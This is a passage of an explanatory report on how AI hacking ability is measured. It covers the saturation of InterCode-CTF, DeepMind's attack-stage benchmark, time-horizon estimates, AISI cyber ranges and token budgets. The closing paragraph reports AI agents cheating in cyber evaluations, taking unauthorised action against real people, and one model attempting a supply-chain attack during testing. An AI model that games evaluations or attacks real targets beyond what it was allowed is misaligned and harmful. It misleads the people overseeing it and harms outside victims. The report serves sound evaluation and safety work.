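### How far the results support Palisade's conclusion

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* concludes that earlier studies "did not access the full extent of models' capabilities". In a post about the work, Palisade Research says the benchmark had seemed hard because of "the lack of effective elicitation strategies". According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, Palisade's researchers later said again that early InterCode-CTF scores had been too low.

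The case is strong for GPT-4o, which was far better at these puzzles than the baseline showed, but weaker for the models in the earlier studies. Palisade raised GPT-4's score from 40 tasks to 53 with repeated attempts, but its published comparisons do not include GPT-4 in the final design. Palisade did not test any Gemini models.

DeepMind's results suggest that model progress also mattered a great deal. If Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro used the same scaffold in the June 2024 results, the newer model solved 34 more tasks without any change to the agent, almost as many as Palisade's redesign added for GPT-4o. Poor elicitation may have lowered Gemini 1.0's score, but Palisade's data doesn't show that a better agent would have brought it close to 95%.

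Palisade describes its methods as simple, and the components were standard and needed little specialised engineering. But Palisade acknowledges in its post that finding the right combination took "significant effort". A developer with only a few days to test a model before release might well miss abilities that several weeks of adjustment would reveal. Palisade warns that malicious users who find better methods could already be exploiting abilities that official tests have missed.

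## Scores near the maximum and the move to harder tests, 2025 to 2026

DeepMind's scores soon matched Palisade's. In *Gemini 2.5*, DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 InterCode-CTF tasks, 11 of the 13 in-house puzzles in its medium tier, and one of the 13 Hack The Box challenges in its hard tier. About a year earlier, Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved 62 of the InterCode-CTF tasks, four of the medium puzzles and none of the hard challenges.

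### Tests that are too easy or too hard

The medium tier had shown much of the progress since Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its scores hardly changed between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. DeepMind concluded that the two lower tiers had become too easy and the top one was still too hard. None of the three helped much in comparing Gemini 2.5 with its predecessors.

A test can distinguish two models only by the tasks that one solves and the other does not, and there are few of these when scores are very high or very low. Suppose a new model has three times the old model's odds of success on every task. If the old model solved 38 of 76 tasks, the new one would solve about 57. If the old model solved 95% of them, the new one would solve only two or three more. If the old model solved one of 13 harder challenges, the new one would on average solve fewer than two more.

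DeepMind's scoring rule also hid differences in reliability. DeepMind gave a model between five and 30 attempts at each challenge in these tiers, depending on complexity, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. With 30 attempts, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 96% chance of getting credit, compared with 100% for a model that never fails.

### A benchmark built from attack stages

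DeepMind got a clearer result from its key skills benchmark, a newer set of challenges. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* explains how Google's researchers based it on real attacks. They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with data on past incidents, and chose seven representative types of attack, such as phishing and malware. They used a standard model that divides an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the final goal, such as stealing data.

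The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They used timelines of real breaches and experts' estimates of the resources each stage requires. They then selected 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs to test the skills that matter at those bottlenecks. They focused on bottlenecks because a model that replaces months of expert work could put an attack within reach of many more people, while speeding up an already easy stage changes little.

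This approach covered skills that InterCode-CTF leaves out. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at operational security (staying hidden during and after an attack), with a success rate of 40%, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, at about 6%. It made syntax errors, fell back on generic strategies and repeated commands with small changes. These failures resembled GPT-4's in 2023.

Gemini 2.5 Pro later solved three times as many of the challenges:

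| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 4/8 | 4/28 | 1/12 | 9/48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7/8 | 14/28 | 6/12 | 27/48 |

The total of 48 apparently leaves out two very simple challenges from the original 50. Part of the increase may reflect the test conditions. In its own comparison, DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts per challenge and other models 10 to 30. Flash models are also smaller than Pro models.

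In DeepMind's evaluations, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning threshold for one of the company's CCLs, the level at which a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. DeepMind judged that the model was still below the CCL but that a revised version might reach it within months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up work on safeguards. No InterCode-CTF score could have triggered this warning, because DeepMind used that benchmark and the other two older tiers only to judge whether a model could automate attacks without human help.

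### What a score near the maximum means

In February 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals ran two newer models on their 78-task version of InterCode-CTF. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 73 tasks (93.6%) and GPT-5.1 solved 70 (89.7%). Both scores are below the 95% that Palisade reported 14 months earlier with much older models, but they don't show that the newer models are worse at hacking.

Palisade allowed five attempts per task, while the Inspect Evals maintainers ran each task once. If Claude's five failures were mostly bad luck, it would have solved most of those tasks with four more attempts at each.

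The task sets also differ. The Inspect Evals version probably still contains the two tasks with flags inside images. If so, an agent that could not read images would score at most 76 out of 78, or 97%.

Sampling error could account for the rest of the gap. The maintainers give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points for Claude, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 99%. The results also don't establish that Claude is better than GPT-5.1. Even if GPT-5.1 failed every task that Claude failed, the two models' results would differ on only three tasks. If two equally good models differed on three tasks, the same one would solve all three a quarter of the time.

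With so few failures, software faults also matter. The maintainers left out Gemini 3 Pro because many of its runs had not finished after more than 40 minutes. Until April 2026, their default agent could also get stuck when a provider's content filter repeatedly blocked the model. A tester would then record a failure even if the model could solve the puzzle.

Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a score of 100% on InterCode-CTF for Claude Opus 4.6 in tests by Lyptus Research, a non-profit AI safety group. The model had one attempt per task and a limit of two million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). The score may not cover all 100 of the benchmark's tasks. Lyptus used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, while an earlier study had used 462 from just three of them, including all 100 from InterCode-CTF, so Lyptus must have left out many tasks from at least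 one of these three.

Saturation can also hide differences between the strongest models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, early comparisons between Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 relied on many benchmarks where scores were close to the maximum. Those scores did not make clear that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Some people had also tested an earlier version that really was close to GPT-5.5.

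### Small models and human time

Weaker models still have room to improve on InterCode-CTF. Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, on 36 of the tasks, and it solved 58% on average in a single attempt. The researchers then raised its performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline, which corresponds to a score above 81%. They used eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, for less than $36, and no help from a stronger model.

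This best result assumes an attacker can start again after a failure, so it compares a single-attempt baseline with a score that allows repeated attempts. Gains were smaller when the attacker had only one attempt. Even so, a developer who releases a model that scores 58% can't assume users will get no more than that from it.

The tasks also serve as short items in studies of time horizons. A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given probability. The method comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a person, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. A common form is

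$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}},$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of three hours has an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, so horizons at different success rates are not directly comparable.

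Sean Peters first applied this method to hacking in June 2025, in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. He estimated that the InterCode-CTF tasks take a person between 10 seconds and 10 minutes. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. He later acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that the study had given models only one attempt per task. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, he describes how the work led to Lyptus Research and a larger study with 10 security professionals.

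Lyptus found a much longer horizon. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could succeed half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. The horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

Better models can explain only part of the jump from six minutes to three hours. At Peters's original doubling time, a year of progress would have raised the horizon to about half an hour. Changes to the tasks, the test conditions and the human times must account for much of the rest. An unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives human times of 4.5 to 41.3 minutes for InterCode-CTF, several times Peters's earlier estimates. Multiplying every human time by the same factor would multiply the horizon by that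 factor but leave the doubling time unchanged, so the growth rate is more dependable than the number of hours.

InterCode-CTF now sits near the bottom of this scale, while the summary gives times of up to 6.8 hours for tasks in the harder benchmarks. InterCode-CTF's short puzzles help place older models, but when a model solves all of them, the results give little information about where its success begins to decline.

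### Harder puzzles and simulated networks

OpenAI has also moved away from easy puzzles. It used three levels of CTF challenge in 2025, but the GPT-5.5 result that Doroshenko lists covers only the hardest, the professional level. High-school puzzles could have added little after GPT-5 placed 25th at ASIS CTF. The professional set is now close to saturation too, since GPT-5.5 solved 96.3% of it within 12 attempts.

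The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had the same problem with its private tasks. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview solved about 95% of AISI's beginner CTF tasks, 85% at the next level and 73% at expert level. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the model had solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt. These tasks take experts eight to 12 hours. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its results comparable over time. Without that limit, AISI says, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

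AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The Last Ones imitates a company network and has 32 steps, and Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. The same version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in three of 10 attempts. Later in 2026, two OpenAI models beat the hardest range AISI had built, as Kovacs reported.

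Long attacks require skills that separate puzzles do not test. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, explains that a model can write code or analyse a network well and still fail to put these steps in order or recover from its own mistakes. Irregular argues that single-task tests hide such failures and so underestimate risk, though hiding a weakness would more naturally make a model look stronger than it is. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex did well on individual tasks but completed none of the longer scenarios. By June 2026, the best average success rate on these scenarios was 36.7%, according to Doroshenko, which left room to measure progress.

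### Token budgets

The first InterCode-CTF agents had 10 turns. AISI and Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. They found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

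Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. Another five points would require doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens.

The cost of a single attempt is still modest. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, attempts cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If attempts cost $10 and one in five works, each success costs $50. Cost per success is high when the token limit is too low for a model to finish, falls as the limit increases, and rises again when the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed. Testers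 can use it to choose a limit, and it is closer than cost per attempt to what an attacker would want to know.

Lyptus obtained a similar result from a less controlled comparison. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the token limit was raised from two million to 10 million. But according to the unsigned summary, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so the model got a second chance as well as more tokens. A second chance should raise the score even without more tokens.

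### Defenders and live targets

Even the hard tests have no one trying to stop the attack. AISI acknowledged in July 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and that agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. An agent can therefore scan a network noisily or try many approaches, whereas a real security team might lock it out after the first few attempts. In AISI's two original ranges, the agent also starts with access to the network, so a success does not show that it could have broken in.

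How much the lack of defenders matters depends on the target. Defenders are a serious obstacle to an attack on a well-protected bank, but many small organisations have nobody watching their networks. DeepMind's CCL for automated attacks concerns organisations with weak security, which an undefended range imitates reasonably well. Results from such a range are much weaker evidence about attacks on critical infrastructure.

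Defenders can also use AI. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that tests of attack alone, including CTFs, don't measure this advantage. RAND had found that most novices in 2025 could not solve hard CTF challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours. People without security expertise can now solve them with AI agents. This is strong evidence that attacks have become easier to carry out, but the number that succeed also depends on how quickly defenders find and repair flaws.

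Some newer tests measure both attack and defence. Anthropic's *Cyber competitions* describes contests in which teams defend a network against live attackers. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026) scores attack and repair separately and examines the attacks that follow a repair. It uses real vulnerabilities with no published solution, which reduces the problem of memorised answers that affected InterCode-CTF.

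Even in more realistic tests, a success may not be genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Realism also makes the tests more dangerous. During a supposedly routine evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In an October follow-up, AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. AISI has since tightened the security of its test systems.
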